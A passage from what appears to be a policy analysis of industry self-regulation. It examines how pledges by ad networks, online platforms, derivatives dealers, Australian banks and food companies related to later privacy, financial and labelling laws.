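| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
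| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

Dixon says companies left because they felt the pressure ease. Trevor Hughes, the NAI's director, blamed the dot-com crash, which hit advertising networks hard. The pressure eased at about the same time as the crash, so the totals do not show how much each contributed.

L90 and 24/7 are listed as full members in November 2001 and as associates a year later. Both were still in business and still belonged to the group, but they had given up the duty to follow its code. 24/7 was a full member again by November 2004. This is better evidence for Dixon's explanation than the fall from twelve members to two, but it concerns only two firms.

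The recovery also began too early for the threat of law to explain it fully. Full membership had risen from two to eight by November 2006, a year before the FTC held its next big meeting on the subject. A healthier advertising market probably explains most of that rise, although Congress was also considering bills against spyware in those years. Dixon reports that several more companies joined, or said they would, once the FTC had scheduled the meeting. By December 2008 the NAI had about two dozen members, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, according to a New York Times article quoted in beSpacific's *The Network Advertising Initiative's Self-Regulatory Code of Conduct 2008*.

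### Whether the opt-out worked

Dixon released her report at the FTC's meeting in November 2007 and argued that the code had failed. On some ordinary combinations of computer and browser, more than half of attempts to install opt-out cookies failed, although the rate varied too much for her to give a single figure. About 30 percent of people deleted their cookies, which could also remove the opt-out. The code also did not cover Flash cookies, which were files that video software stored and that could still identify people who had opted out of ordinary cookies.

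She was equally critical of enforcement. TRUSTe, the outside company that handled complaints, reported 30 of them in March 2002. It then published less and less detail, and from September 2006 it reported nothing about the NAI. In 2005 it was also an associate member of the NAI, the group it was supposed to police.

Two weeks before her report came out, the NAI told the FTC that people had visited its opt-out page about a million times in 2006. Hughes, who spoke just before Dixon at the meeting, said the NAI received 600 to 700 requests for help a year, that about 70 of these turned into complaints, and that it resolved them all. He added that the code was never meant to cover all online advertising, and that people could also block cookies in their browsers.

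These figures do not refute most of Dixon's criticism. The number of visits does not show how many people opted out, and the Network Advertising Initiative (2009) later counted only about 300,000 people going through the opt-out process in a year. One would also expect few complaints if few people knew they could opt out.

Dixon is less convincing on membership. She doubts that the NAI ever represented a majority of the industry, and quotes an advertising expert who counted about ten full members among at least 50 companies in 2007. But the FTC's figure of 90 percent in 2000 measured revenue, and ten large networks can carry most of an industry's advertising. The NAI's code also did little to burden newcomers, who could stay out, as forty or so companies did.

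Few web users had heard of the promise, so the networks probably didn't write it to appeal to them. The networks may have been writing for the websites that carried their advertisements, but the FTC is the more obvious audience.

### A broader code in 2008

In December 2007 the FTC proposed principles for the industry to adopt. ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules* reported that the NAI decided to update its code partly in response. *A Moment of Privacy* (2009), a newsletter from the law firm Proskauer, attributed the new code to renewed interest from the FTC and Congress, and the New York Times reported that the NAI hoped to head off legislation.

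The Network Advertising Initiative's *2008 NAI Principles* (2008) met several of Dixon's objections. The new code covered any tracking technology, and a footnote named Flash cookies. Members had to disclose roughly how long they kept data, undergo an annual compliance review, and state in their privacy policies that they followed the code. The NAI could refer violators to the FTC.

The new code tightened some rules on sensitive data and loosened others. The old ban had applied only to data that identified a person. The new code required consent for sensitive data even when it did not identify anyone, and it added precise location to the list of sensitive data. But it also let members use sensitive medical data with the person's consent, which the old code had forbidden, and it removed sexual behaviour and orientation from the list. The NAI said it would develop this provision further.

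Overall, the networks promised more as the threat of law returned, which fits the view that they made pledges to forestall a law. If they had feared being held to their pledges, we would expect them to have promised less, or at least to have avoided a rule that made each of them repeat the promise under its own name.

But the threat was conditional. The Congressional Research Service (2009) noted that the FTC preferred self-regulation to government intervention in online advertising, so a firm could reasonably think a better code would satisfy the agency. When the FTC published its final principles in February 2009, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that this might be the industry's "last clear chance", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*.

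That July, the industry again responded to official pressure with a wider pledge. Five advertising, marketing and business associations published joint principles, which the Network Advertising Initiative (2009) welcomed. The principles extended self-regulation well beyond the networks, since one of the five associations, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, had more than 350 members. The Digital Advertising Alliance later took over running the principles.

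### When the states passed laws

The NAI kept tightening its code for another decade. A version that took effect in 2020 barred members from targeting anyone under 16 based on their online behaviour. But the NAI stopped enforcing the code on 1 July 2023, citing the need to reflect state law on its *Accountability* page. In December 2024 it replaced the code with a framework of five short principles (Network Advertising Initiative, 2024). Members must now offer a choice about tracking only for activities "which require choice under applicable laws".

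State laws share much of the industry's basic approach. Most let companies track people for advertising until they object, and many require consent for sensitive data. But the similarity does not show that legislators copied the NAI, because people could already opt out of junk mail and sales calls, and the FTC had been promoting notice and choice for years.

The laws replaced the opt-out cookie. More than a dozen states recognise browser signals such as Global Privacy Control, which people use to tell each website they visit not to sell or share their data. Loeb & Loeb's *NAI Opt-Out Tool Sunset and CPPA GPC Receipt Confirmation* (2025) reports that the NAI retired its own tools on 15 September 2025 and now offers a browser extension that sends the signal. The signal is closer in spirit to the Do Not Track proposal that privacy groups made in October 2007, which the FTC (2007) cited, than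 to anything in the NAI's codes.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) no longer requires its members to provide the opt-out they had promised since 2000, and some people have no legal right to replace it. Most states have no comprehensive privacy law. MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead* notes that the laws of Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana do not appear to let people refuse targeting based on data that is not linked to an identifiable person. The NAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says its website still links to the Digital Advertising Alliance's opt-out tools.

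Leigh Freund, the NAI's president, told MediaPost, "We didn't want to be a 51st state law." She explained in IAPP's *Inside NAI's new Self-Regulatory Framework* that a detailed code might impose requirements different from those of the states. That is a sensible reason for dropping the code's definitions, which could clash with legal ones, but it doesn't explain why the NAI dropped the opt-out in states that had no law for it to clash with. Forestalling explains this, because a promise made to prevent a law serves little purpose after the laws have passed. Members also no longer had to leave the group to escape the promise. The NAI has 74 members and kept 92 percent of its existing ones in its latest review cycle.

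### Children's privacy

Advertisers' guidelines on children fared differently, because Congress legislated within about two years and gave industry codes a role in the law. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which the advertising industry set up in 1974, added guidance on websites in 1996, asking advertisers to make reasonable efforts to get a parent's permission before collecting a child's details. But when the FTC surveyed 212 children's sites in 1998, 89 percent collected personal information, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it.

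Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. The law required parental consent for children under 13 and defined verifiable consent as "any reasonable effort (taking into consideration available technology)" to inform parents and get their authorisation. This is close to CARU's approach, which was also flexible about method. But FTC staff had taken a similar position in a 1997 letter about a website called KidsCom, so Congress could have got the idea from the agency. The law went further than either by giving parents a right to see what a site had collected and to stop further use of it.

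The act also contains a safe harbour for websites that follow industry guidelines approved by the FTC. In 2001 CARU's programme became the first to win approval. By then its guidelines had to match the statute, so the law shaped them at least as much as they had shaped it. The NAI's 2008 code for ad networks took its definition of a child from the act and referred members that relied on children's personal data to CARU's guidelines.

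CARU's code remained useful to companies after codification because following it protected them from liability. The NAI's code gave no such protection under state law. This legal difference may explain why only CARU's code survived, even if CARU and the NAI were equally sincere.

### Promises a regulator can enforce

Outside a few areas such as children's data, American federal privacy law has long relied on what companies choose to promise. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that it mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove intent to mislead. The usual result is an order to stop, and a company that breaks the order can be fined, as Google was in the Safari case.

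A privacy policy thus works much like a pledge under an own-promise law. The NAI required members to declare in their own policies that they followed its code, so each company made a claim that the FTC could test. This requirement also gave the companies a reason to word their other promises loosely.

Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a score for comparing this looseness across policies. They distinguish open-ended conditions ("as appropriate"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and indefinite quantities ("certain"). The invented sentence "We may share certain information with partners as appropriate" contains three of the four and rules out almost nothing. The researchers used language-processing software to apply the score, then compared the results with two benchmarks to test whether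 notices that a government requires are clearer than those that companies write for the market.

That comparison is only indirect evidence about the fear of enforcement. A law that requires a company to answer particular questions can make its notice clearer because the company can leave less out. Deception law doesn't require those answers and punishes only false statements. Mandatory notices could therefore be clearer even if the risk of a deception case makes voluntary promises vaguer.

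Bradley explains in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that a policy's wording matters even when no regulator is involved, because the people who most often interpret it are company employees deciding whether it allows a new use of data. The policy constrains them only if even a reading favorable to the company would forbid that use.

Other evidence goes against the idea that legal risk makes companies careful. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) examined 249 policies and found that 27 percent claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. The policies that made this claim were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements. A company worried about deception cases should be very reluctant to make a claim that anyone can check by comparing the two documents, so these companies probably thought nobody would check.

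### The EU disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation allows an unusually direct comparison of companies' pledges over time, because companies sign up to it measure by measure and did so both earlier and just before codification. The code dates from 2018 and was strengthened in 2022. It covers political advertising, fact-checking, researchers' access to data, and ways to stop advertising revenue from reaching those who spread disinformation.

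The platforms that signed the 2022 code knew it was meant to be tied to law, because its preamble states the aim "to become a Code of Conduct" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Hermanns (2025) reports in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* that the signatories asked for the conversion in October 2024. The European Commission endorsed it on 13 February 2025. Since 1 July 2025, independent auditors have checked each year whether signatories keep their commitments, and the code has served as a benchmark for whether the largest platforms are doing enough about the risks they create. Signing remains voluntary, but a platform that refuses without a good explanation may find it harder to show that it complies with the DSA.

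In January 2025 the Commission published the platforms' new lists of commitments. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* (2025) compared them with the 2022 lists. The group has signed the code and wants it to be strong, but its counts come from the companies' own documents. The table adds up the group's figures for each company's services, so a measure adopted for three services counts three times.

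| Company | Services | Measures, 2022 | Measures, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | | 845 | 581 | −31% |

Services cut fact-checking the most, from an average of 6.6 measures each to 2.4. The average for scrutiny of where advertisements appear, the part of the code on advertising revenue, fell from 6.6 to 4.1.

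Some of the withdrawals have an ordinary business explanation. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped every measure on political advertising because Microsoft and TikTok do not allow it and Google was about to stop it in the EU. Democracy Reporting International objects that companies must still enforce a ban and report on it. Even excluding political advertising, the average service's commitments fell by 28 percent.

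American politics is another possible cause. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the incoming administration was expected to press for weaker regulation abroad. This may help explain why fact-checking was cut most. It does not explain the differences between companies, since Meta cut least and kept nearly all of its European fact-checking measures, though it reserved the right to reconsider. Microsoft, which had announced no such change, cut most. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* also notes that several of the same platforms accepted the integration of a separate code on hate speech into the DSA.

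The companies' own explanations point more directly to enforcement. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several measures, and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. Democracy Reporting International considers this complaint weak, because the code attaches specific indicators to its commitments, such as how many times people saw a media literacy tool. If LinkedIn meant what it wrote, though, vague wording had become a risk to the company, because a vague pledge protects a firm much less once an auditor, rather than the firm itself, decides what it means.

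Platforms may not have been keeping some of the promises they abandoned. Democracy Reporting International cites *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), a review of platforms' compliance with the voluntary code, among studies that found only partial compliance and significant gaps in reporting. A company that was not keeping a promise in 2024 had a strong reason to withdraw it before the auditors arrived. In other cases the law may have made a promise redundant. Every platform that had promised to help fund an independent body to vet researchers withdrew that promise, and under the DSA national regulators now do the vetting.

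Differences between services give mixed support to the enforcement explanation. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the DSA's scope, each dropped 9 percent of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram, which are inside it, dropped 14 and 15 percent. All four have the same owner and faced the same politics. The difference is in the expected direction, but for each messaging service it rests on three measures. Microsoft Advertising and Google Advertising fit less well, because they cut their commitments by 57 and 39 percent although the Commission has not designated either as a very large platform.

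The platforms had known since 2022 that the code was meant to become part of the law, and they still signed up to well over half of its measures on average. Each platform could drop any measure before the first audit, so holding back in 2022 would have lost them goodwill with the Commission and gained them very little. Under the ratchet argument, we would expect them to have been more cautious, but that argument applies only when a firm cannot take its pledge back before the law arrives.

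## Finance: which promises firms let the law enforce

The platforms that signed the EU disinformation code could choose which of its measures auditors would check. Under a 2020 law, Australia's banking trade association and a regulator could agree which promises in the industry's code would carry a fine if a bank broke them. By June 2024 they had agreed on none. In 1995, America's largest derivatives dealers delayed legislation by offering a code before Congress acted, and the law came only after a financial crisis.

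### Six dealers and a fifteen-year wait

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share index. Dealers sell many derivatives privately, or "over the counter", on terms written for one customer. In the early 1990s Wall Street's big securities firms ran much of this business through affiliates that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated. In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended a law to close this gap in regulation.

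The firms had acted first. On 7 April the Securities Industry Association (1994) wrote to the SEC on behalf of eight dealers, offering regular reports, guidelines to protect investors, and standards for capital, the firm's own money that absorbs its losses. In August John Dingell, who chaired the House commerce committee, wrote to the SEC about a framework, and the agency convened six dealers to draft one. They published it in March 1995, weeks after derivatives losses destroyed the British bank Barings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995), the six did more than 90 percent of the business and hoped to prevent a crackdown in Congress.

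GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) describes what the six firms agreed to do. They would follow guidance on internal controls and have outside auditors check that they did. Every quarter they would report their revenue, trading volumes and 20 largest credit exposures, with codes in place of customers' names. They would use their own computer models to estimate the loss they should expect to exceed in only one week out of 100, or about once every two years. They also wrote guidelines on dealing with less expert customers. Five of the firms sent every agreed report through August 1996. The sixth, CS First Boston, had an affiliate that already reported to the Bank of England.

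The framework had no penalty for a firm that stopped reporting, and it did not cover the three insurance companies in the business. It also set no capital standard. Bank regulators multiply a loss estimate by a fixed number to get the capital a bank must hold, and the dealers rejected any such multiplier. They had seemed to offer more in April 1994, when they proposed developing capital standards based on their own models. Between that proposal and the framework, the Democrats lost control of Congress and Dingell lost his chairmanship. The dealers may have promised less because the threat of legislation was weaker, as the forestalling view predicts. But the SEC helped write the framework, and it may not have wanted a capital standard yet either.

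The wording was loosest where it concerned customers. In a House Committee on Commerce (1995) letter, Dingell and Edward Markey noted that the firms had "agreed to adopt" the practice of giving new customers a written statement of the main risks. Under the guideline itself, a firm only "should consider providing" one. Under another guideline, firms that performed calculations for a customer were to make a good-faith effort to get them right, and the two congressmen asked when a firm would ever want them wrong. They warned that "wishy-washy guidelines" would not protect the firms from liability, apparently because they suspected the guidelines were meant to do so.

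The suspicion was reasonable, because the SEC had taken action against a Bankers Trust subsidiary three months earlier, and a customer suing a dealer could have quoted a definite promise in court. The confidential reports to regulators, which no customer would see, were far more specific.

Congress passed no law regulating these derivatives for fifteen years, though the pledge was only one possible reason. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, said in 1995 that he had resisted asking for a law, partly because he would not have known what to ask for. A working group of federal regulators later advised leaving the derivatives alone because sophisticated customers need less protection than ordinary investors. Nine trade groups endorsed the advice, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*, and Congress largely followed it in 2000.

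In 2004 the SEC started a second voluntary scheme, offering to supervise investment banks as whole groups. The five largest joined, which gave them a supervisor that foreign regulators would recognise. In September 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the agency's chairman said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and complained that the banks could leave whenever they liked (SEC, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, 2008).

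Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The CFTC's *Business Conduct Standards for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants With Counterparties* (2010), which proposed rules to implement part of the Act, cites the 1995 framework in a footnote, along with several other industry and official reports. The agency wrote that it had modelled its rules on existing standards where it could. The final version, published under the same title in 2012, kept most of the proposal. The table compares the framework with the Act and its rules for swaps, the largest class of these contracts.

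| Subject | 1995 framework | Dodd-Frank Act and its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Six volunteers, free to leave | All swap dealers, which must register |
| Warning customers of risks | Firms "should consider" a written statement | Dealers must disclose material risks |
| Showing how a contract could lose money | Good-faith effort at accuracy, if the firm offers the analysis | Dealers must provide the analysis for some swaps if the customer asks |
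| Capital | Loss estimates, but no standard | Capital requirements |
| Standardised contracts | Nothing | Clearing through a central body, and trading on regulated venues |
| Breach | No consequence specified | Regulators can take enforcement action |

The law kept the dealers' topics but turned their suggestions into duties. The statute came so much later that it is very unlikely anyone in 1995 softened a sentence with it in mind. They would have worried much more about a lawsuit or a bill in the next session of Congress. The CFTC's *Revisions to Business Conduct and Swap Documentation Requirements for Swap Dealers* (2025) has since relaxed some of the duties for swaps that both sides intend to clear immediately.

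Dealers promised less as the compulsory rules arrived. For some years, the largest had sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York letters voluntarily committing to process trades more efficiently. FX Markets' *FX dealers commit to greater standardisation in latest Fed letter* called one set of commitments, from 14 dealers, "modest" and described an industry preoccupied with complying with the new rules. FX Markets' *Future of OTC operational commitments under review* reported that supervisors were also reconsidering the letters' purpose. The dealers may have been holding back, but it is at least as likely that the staff needed to keep new promises were busy with legal deadlines.

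### The question put to Australia's banks

Australian banks have had a code of practice since 1993. Its promises form part of the customer's contract, so a customer can sue over them or complain to an ombudsman. In March 2018, the month a royal commission on misconduct in finance opened its hearings, the banks' trade body announced that all its retail bank members would have to sign the code (Australian Banking Association, *New Banking Code of Practice will be compulsory, binding and enforceable*, 2018).

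The association had reason to think that others might make the code compulsory. According to the Australian Treasury's *Industry Codes in the Financial Sector* (2019), a member of parliament had introduced a bill on the subject in 2017, and official proposals would have required firms to sign approved codes and be contractually bound by them.

Kenneth Hayne, the former judge who led the royal commission, wanted to go further. He recommended that approved codes be allowed to contain "enforceable code provisions", and that a firm breaking one would break the law (reproduced in *Enforceability of Financial Services Industry Codes*). The trade bodies did not oppose this. The Financial Services Council, which represented life insurers and fund managers, supported it. The Australian Banking Association's *Enforceability of Codes* (2019) stressed that Hayne also meant to preserve self-regulation.

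In December 2020, the Australian Parliament legislated to make some promises in financial industry codes enforceable. A promise qualifies if a firm makes it to a customer about their dealings and a breach is likely to do the customer significant and direct harm. The financial regulator, ASIC, cannot choose the enforceable promises alone. A trade body decides whether to seek approval for its code (Australian Treasury, *Explanatory Memorandum*, 2020), and it must then agree to each enforceable provision. ASIC's main power in this process is to withhold approval. The banks could therefore veto state enforcement of any of their own promises, which few industries can do.

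Australia's banks have kept enforceable provisions out of their code at every revision. In January 2021, ASIC approved changes to the code without making any provision enforceable, because the Australian Banking Association planned to consider the matter in a review later that year (ASIC 2021). After the review, the association announced that it would propose no enforceable provisions for the next update (*ABA response to recommendations*, 2022). The new code, which ASIC approved in June 2024, has none.

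Hayne had wanted the same treatment for insurers' codes. Only a code approved by ASIC can contain enforceable provisions, and the general insurers' 2020 code operated without that approval.

### What the banks refused, and what they offered

Mike Callaghan, a former Treasury official, conducted the review, which was published as the Australian Banking Association's *Independent Review* (2021). The association told him that only a few provisions should be designated as enforceable. It argued that customers already had ways to enforce the code, and that designating many provisions would turn self-regulation into delegated legislation, with ASIC displacing the code's own monitoring committee.

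Callaghan largely agreed. He wrote that if most of the code became enforceable in this way, banks would have less reason to promise more than the law requires. Consumer groups had the same fear, but they still wanted ASIC to enforce every clause that went beyond existing law, gave material protection and was reasonably specific. A bank could avoid such a rule just by making its promises less specific.

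Clause 10, for example, promised to treat customers in a "fair, reasonable and ethical manner". Hayne had suggested making it enforceable. The association objected that a broad promise is harder to enforce than a precise one. Callaghan replied that ASIC already enforced a very similar duty in the Corporations Act, to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". He recommended copying the Act's words into the code, and thought clause 10 should become enforceable only if the two wordings stayed different. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, ASIC considered designating the clause as enforceable. The association then adopted the Act's wording, so the clause no longer needed its own penalty.

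The penalties suggest that the trade body did not rewrite the promise to stop the law from enforcing it. In 2021, breaking the Corporations Act duty could cost a bank up to A$555 million, while the maximum penalty for breaking an enforceable code provision was 300 penalty units, or about A$67,000 at the rate then in force. The switch therefore did almost nothing to reduce the fines a bank could face. Banks more probably wanted to avoid answering for the same conduct under two slightly different tests. The rewrite did remove the word "ethical". Callaghan thought this would rarely matter to customers, but consumer groups thought it sometimes would.

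The association refused another of his proposals, an enforceable promise to take "all reasonable steps" to have proper compliance systems, even though it had itself suggested the "reasonable steps" wording to soften such a duty. It gave the same reason as before, that the law already required such systems and banks might face "double penalties". It added that Hayne had been thinking of contract terms, not of how a bank runs itself.

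Small-business lending is a better test because it is mostly not covered by legislation, so a bank would seldom face two penalties for one failure. Callaghan named the small-business provisions as possible candidates for enforcement. The association put none forward, and according to the consumer groups it wanted to limit enforceable provisions to matters within ASIC's jurisdiction, which might have excluded small-business lending. Yet the banks were willing to promise small businesses more, provided that ASIC could not fine them under the code for falling short. The new code covers businesses with borrowings of up to A$5 million, up from A$3 million, which made 10,000 more firms eligible, according to ASIC.

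One reason a bank would accept lawsuits from customers but not modest fines from ASIC may be that customers seldom use the code. In a 2021 survey by the association, 15 percent of consumers had heard of it. A regulator reads the whole text and can look for the same failure across thousands of accounts. The association also complained about ASIC displacing the monitoring committee, which suggests that it cared about who would interpret the code as well as what a breach would cost.

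Much of the detail on how to carry out the code's promises is in industry guidelines that the association publishes separately. Callaghan wanted banks to treat these guidelines as related to the code. The association answered that it would state clearly that they are not part of the code and that customers cannot enforce them by contract. The arrangement did not start as a way to avoid enforcement, since a reviewer had recommended putting detail in guidelines in 2017, but it leaves some of the most specific wording with the least legal force.

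New legislation also gave the banks a reason to remove promises from their code. In its *ABA submission to CP 373*, the Australian Banking Association argued that the code should be simpler and should cover what the law does not. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the 2024 text drops some provisions that statutes now cover. The association also proposed removing the promise to act with the care and skill of "a diligent and prudent banker", but restored it after ASIC's consultation. The head of the Financial Rights Legal Centre praised that decision in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Consumer advocates welcome revised Banking Code of Practice with incremental improvements noted*.

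### Buy now, pay later

The same 2022 response contains an unusually clear case of a trade body declining to make a promise because a law was coming. Buy-now-pay-later firms let shoppers pay in instalments, usually without interest but with a fee for paying late. Callaghan wanted banks offering these products to commit to credit checks and eligibility rules. The association noted that the government was consulting on regulation and put off the question until the government had decided.

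A bank may have waited for the law to avoid redoing work, rather than to influence the law. If it had written its own credit check in 2022, it might have had to rebuild it two years later, whether or not it worried that a voluntary pledge would become a legal requirement. Either way, customers went without the promise while banks waited.

Specialist buy now, pay later providers adopted a code through the Australian Finance Industry Association in March 2021, when most of their products fell outside Australia's consumer credit law. Parliament extended the law to them in 2024, with effect from June 2025.

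The code required signatories to assess whether a product suited the customer and to check more thoroughly for larger sums. The law requires providers to hold a credit licence and to assess that the credit is not unsuitable, although they may choose a lighter version of the test that other lenders face. The firms promised to cap late fees but each chose its own cap, and the government now sets limits by regulation. They also promised to help customers in hardship, and that promise became a statutory right to ask for changed repayments.

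The law kept the code's subjects and, to some extent, its idea of lighter checks for smaller loans, but it no longer let firms choose the numbers. Lighter checks suit firms that rely on quick approval at the checkout, so their pledge plausibly shaped the law in their favor. However, officials had their own reason to adopt lighter checks, since a full mortgage-style inquiry makes little sense for a small purchase such as a pair of shoes.

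### A code that stayed with its authors

Britain's Takeover Code became law with much less friction. City of London institutions published it in 1968, after several bitter takeover battles, and set up a Panel to run it because they wanted to avoid an American-style statutory regulator. The Panel had no legal powers of its own, so it relied on public censure and on the willingness of banks and the Stock Exchange to shun anyone who defied it.

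Britain gave its takeover rules legal force because a 2004 EU directive required every member state to do so by May 2006. British practitioners had long resisted a statute because they feared companies would use lawsuits to delay bids. The final directive let governments appoint a private body as supervisor, and Britain appointed the Panel. The Companies Act 2006 lets the Panel write and amend the rules and ask a court to enforce them. It also stops companies from suing one another for breach of a rule.

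Parliament therefore gave legal force to the Panel's decisions instead of copying the code into a statute. The Panel had run takeovers for nearly forty years and could change a rule faster than Parliament, and the City would have fought any other arrangement. The Panel kept the power to interpret its own code, whereas Australia's banks stood to lose that power to ASIC. The code's drafters in 1968 can hardly have foreseen this, since Britain had not yet joined the European Community.

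### Terms that suited the largest firms

The derivatives dealers' treatment of capital is the clearest sign of a pledge written for incumbents. Their 1994 letter proposed standards based on each dealer's own risk models, which a small competitor would have found expensive to build and defend. The 1995 framework used such models to estimate losses, and GAO found that regulators were studying whether the models could also be used in capital rules. In 2004, the SEC let the biggest investment banks calculate capital with their own models.

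The old rules required a regulated dealer to hold capital equal to the full amount that customers owed it on interest-rate swaps. Dealers with good models could fairly argue that these rules measured risk badly. Still, the term on capital helped the signing firms more than any other term in the 1994 letter, and the regulator eventually accepted it.

There is little comparable evidence from Australia. The banking code binds large and small members alike, and neither Callaghan nor the consumer groups accused the big banks of using it against smaller ones. A more important gap is that the published responses give the association's reasons for refusing enforceable provisions, but not whether its members had already softened any clause in case ASIC asked to make it enforceable. Successive drafts of the small-business chapter would help show this, because that is where banks had the most to lose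 from a specific promise and could not argue that an existing penalty was enough.

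## Food labelling: whose label design the law adopted

A food label is easier to compare with a later law than a banking code is, because companies print their choices on the packet. Anyone can see which facts they included or left out, and whether they told shoppers that a food is unhealthy. If an industry designed its label hoping lawmakers would copy it, those choices should appear in the law.

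### The scan code and the GMO law

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels, starting in July 2016, on food made from genetically modified organisms (GMOs). The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), which represented the large American food companies, sued Vermont and asked Congress for a single national standard. In July 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have overridden state laws and left GMO labels voluntary.

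GMA launched SmartLabel on 2 December 2015, while that bill was waiting in the Senate. Companies that joined would print a code on the packet, which shoppers could scan with a phone to see a web page about the product. According to Mintz's *What Does GMA's SmartLabel Initiative Mean for False Advertising Litigation?* (2015), more than 30 companies had already signed up, and the pages could show whether any ingredient came from GMOs.

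The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) openly connected SmartLabel with the bill. In its launch release, it urged Congress to replace "a patchwork of state labeling mandates" and predicted that uptake could triple with a uniform standard for GMOs. CEO Update's *Grocery Manufacturers Association rolls out digital labeling initiative* reported that many companies had agreed to disclose GMOs through SmartLabel but still wanted a national standard that spelled out when a food needed a label. In *Nothing smart about “Smart Label”* (2015), published on launch day, the campaign group GMWatch accused GMA of wanting the code to replace mandatory labels.

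It is harder to show that GMA designed the scheme for Congress. In February 2015 Tom Vilsack, the agriculture secretary, told a House committee that shoppers could get GMO information by scanning a code with their phones, so GMA may have been building something it knew the administration would accept. But the bill GMA backed that year required no disclosure, so it didn't call for a scan code. Most of the information on a SmartLabel page also has nothing to do with GMOs. GMA cited a poll of 902 grocery shoppers, but the interviews ended on 15 November, 17 days before the launch. That was too late to affect the design, though in time for the publicity. I think the companies wanted something like SmartLabel anyway, and that GMA timed and presented it with the bill in mind.

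The voluntary bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. Vermont's law took effect on 1 July, and four weeks later a compromise became federal law.

| Question | SmartLabel, 2015 | Federal law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company disclose GMOs? | No, and it can leave the scheme at any time | Yes |
| How does it disclose them? | Scan code | Text, a symbol or a scan code, as the manufacturer chooses |
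| Where is the information online? | Among other details about the product | On the first page, with no marketing |
| Who decides which foods count? | Each company | The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) |
| What happens to state labelling laws? | GMA wanted Congress to override them | The federal law overrides them |

GMA failed to keep disclosure voluntary, but it kept the scan code and got rid of the state laws. Jaffe, the biotechnology director of a consumer group, named SmartLabel when he explained which kinds of link would satisfy the law.

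Congress was unsure whether shoppers could use the codes, so it ordered USDA to study the question within a year and to offer "additional and comparable options" if codes did not give people enough access. The consultancy Deloitte carried out the study in 2017 and found that 85 percent of the shoppers it tested had technical trouble scanning the codes. USDA accepted that codes alone were not enough. Its 2018 rule let manufacturers instead print a line inviting shoppers to send a text message, but they could still print only a code.

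The supermarket chain Natural Grocers, other retailers and campaign groups sued USDA. In 2022 a district court sent the code and text-message options back to USDA but left them in force, according to FDA Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Sends USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS) Back to Drawing Board* (2025). On 31 October 2025 the federal appeals court held that the judge should have struck them down. The appeals court also rejected an exemption for highly refined foods in which tests cannot detect modified genetic material, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). The old rule stays in force until the district court issues its order and USDA writes a replacement. Patel and Luo, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, note that the standard became fully mandatory only in 2022, less than four years before the industry's preferred option lost in court.

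The companies that gained were those that did not want GMOs mentioned on the packet. *Food Giants Announce Major New Labeling Initiative* (Haspel, 2015) quotes GMA's explanation that a code gives shoppers "instantaneous access" to detailed information on thousands of products. That is a good reason to print a code, but not to leave out a written statement. There is little sign that the large companies wanted to raise their rivals' costs, because small manufacturers could print a telephone number instead. Among their rivals, shops and brands that sell food without GMOs had the most to lose if shoppers didn't notice the difference, which may be why a grocer led the lawsuit.

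### Facts Up Front

GMA and the supermarkets' trade body had introduced an earlier label for the front of the packet in January 2011, while the government was working on its own. They soon named it Facts Up Front. It gives the calories, saturated fat, sodium and sugars in a serving, and a company may add up to two nutrients that people are supposed to eat more of, such as fibre. The label doesn't show whether an amount is high or low.

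At the time, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, was halfway through a study of front-of-pack labels for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and another agency. It had published one report in October 2010 and would publish the second a year later. The companies also knew that the FDA was interested. In 2009, after the agency said it would examine such labels, they had suspended an earlier scheme, Smart Choices, which had put a green tick on the sugary cereal Froot Loops.

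| | Facts Up Front, 2011 | Institute of Medicine, October 2011 | FDA proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
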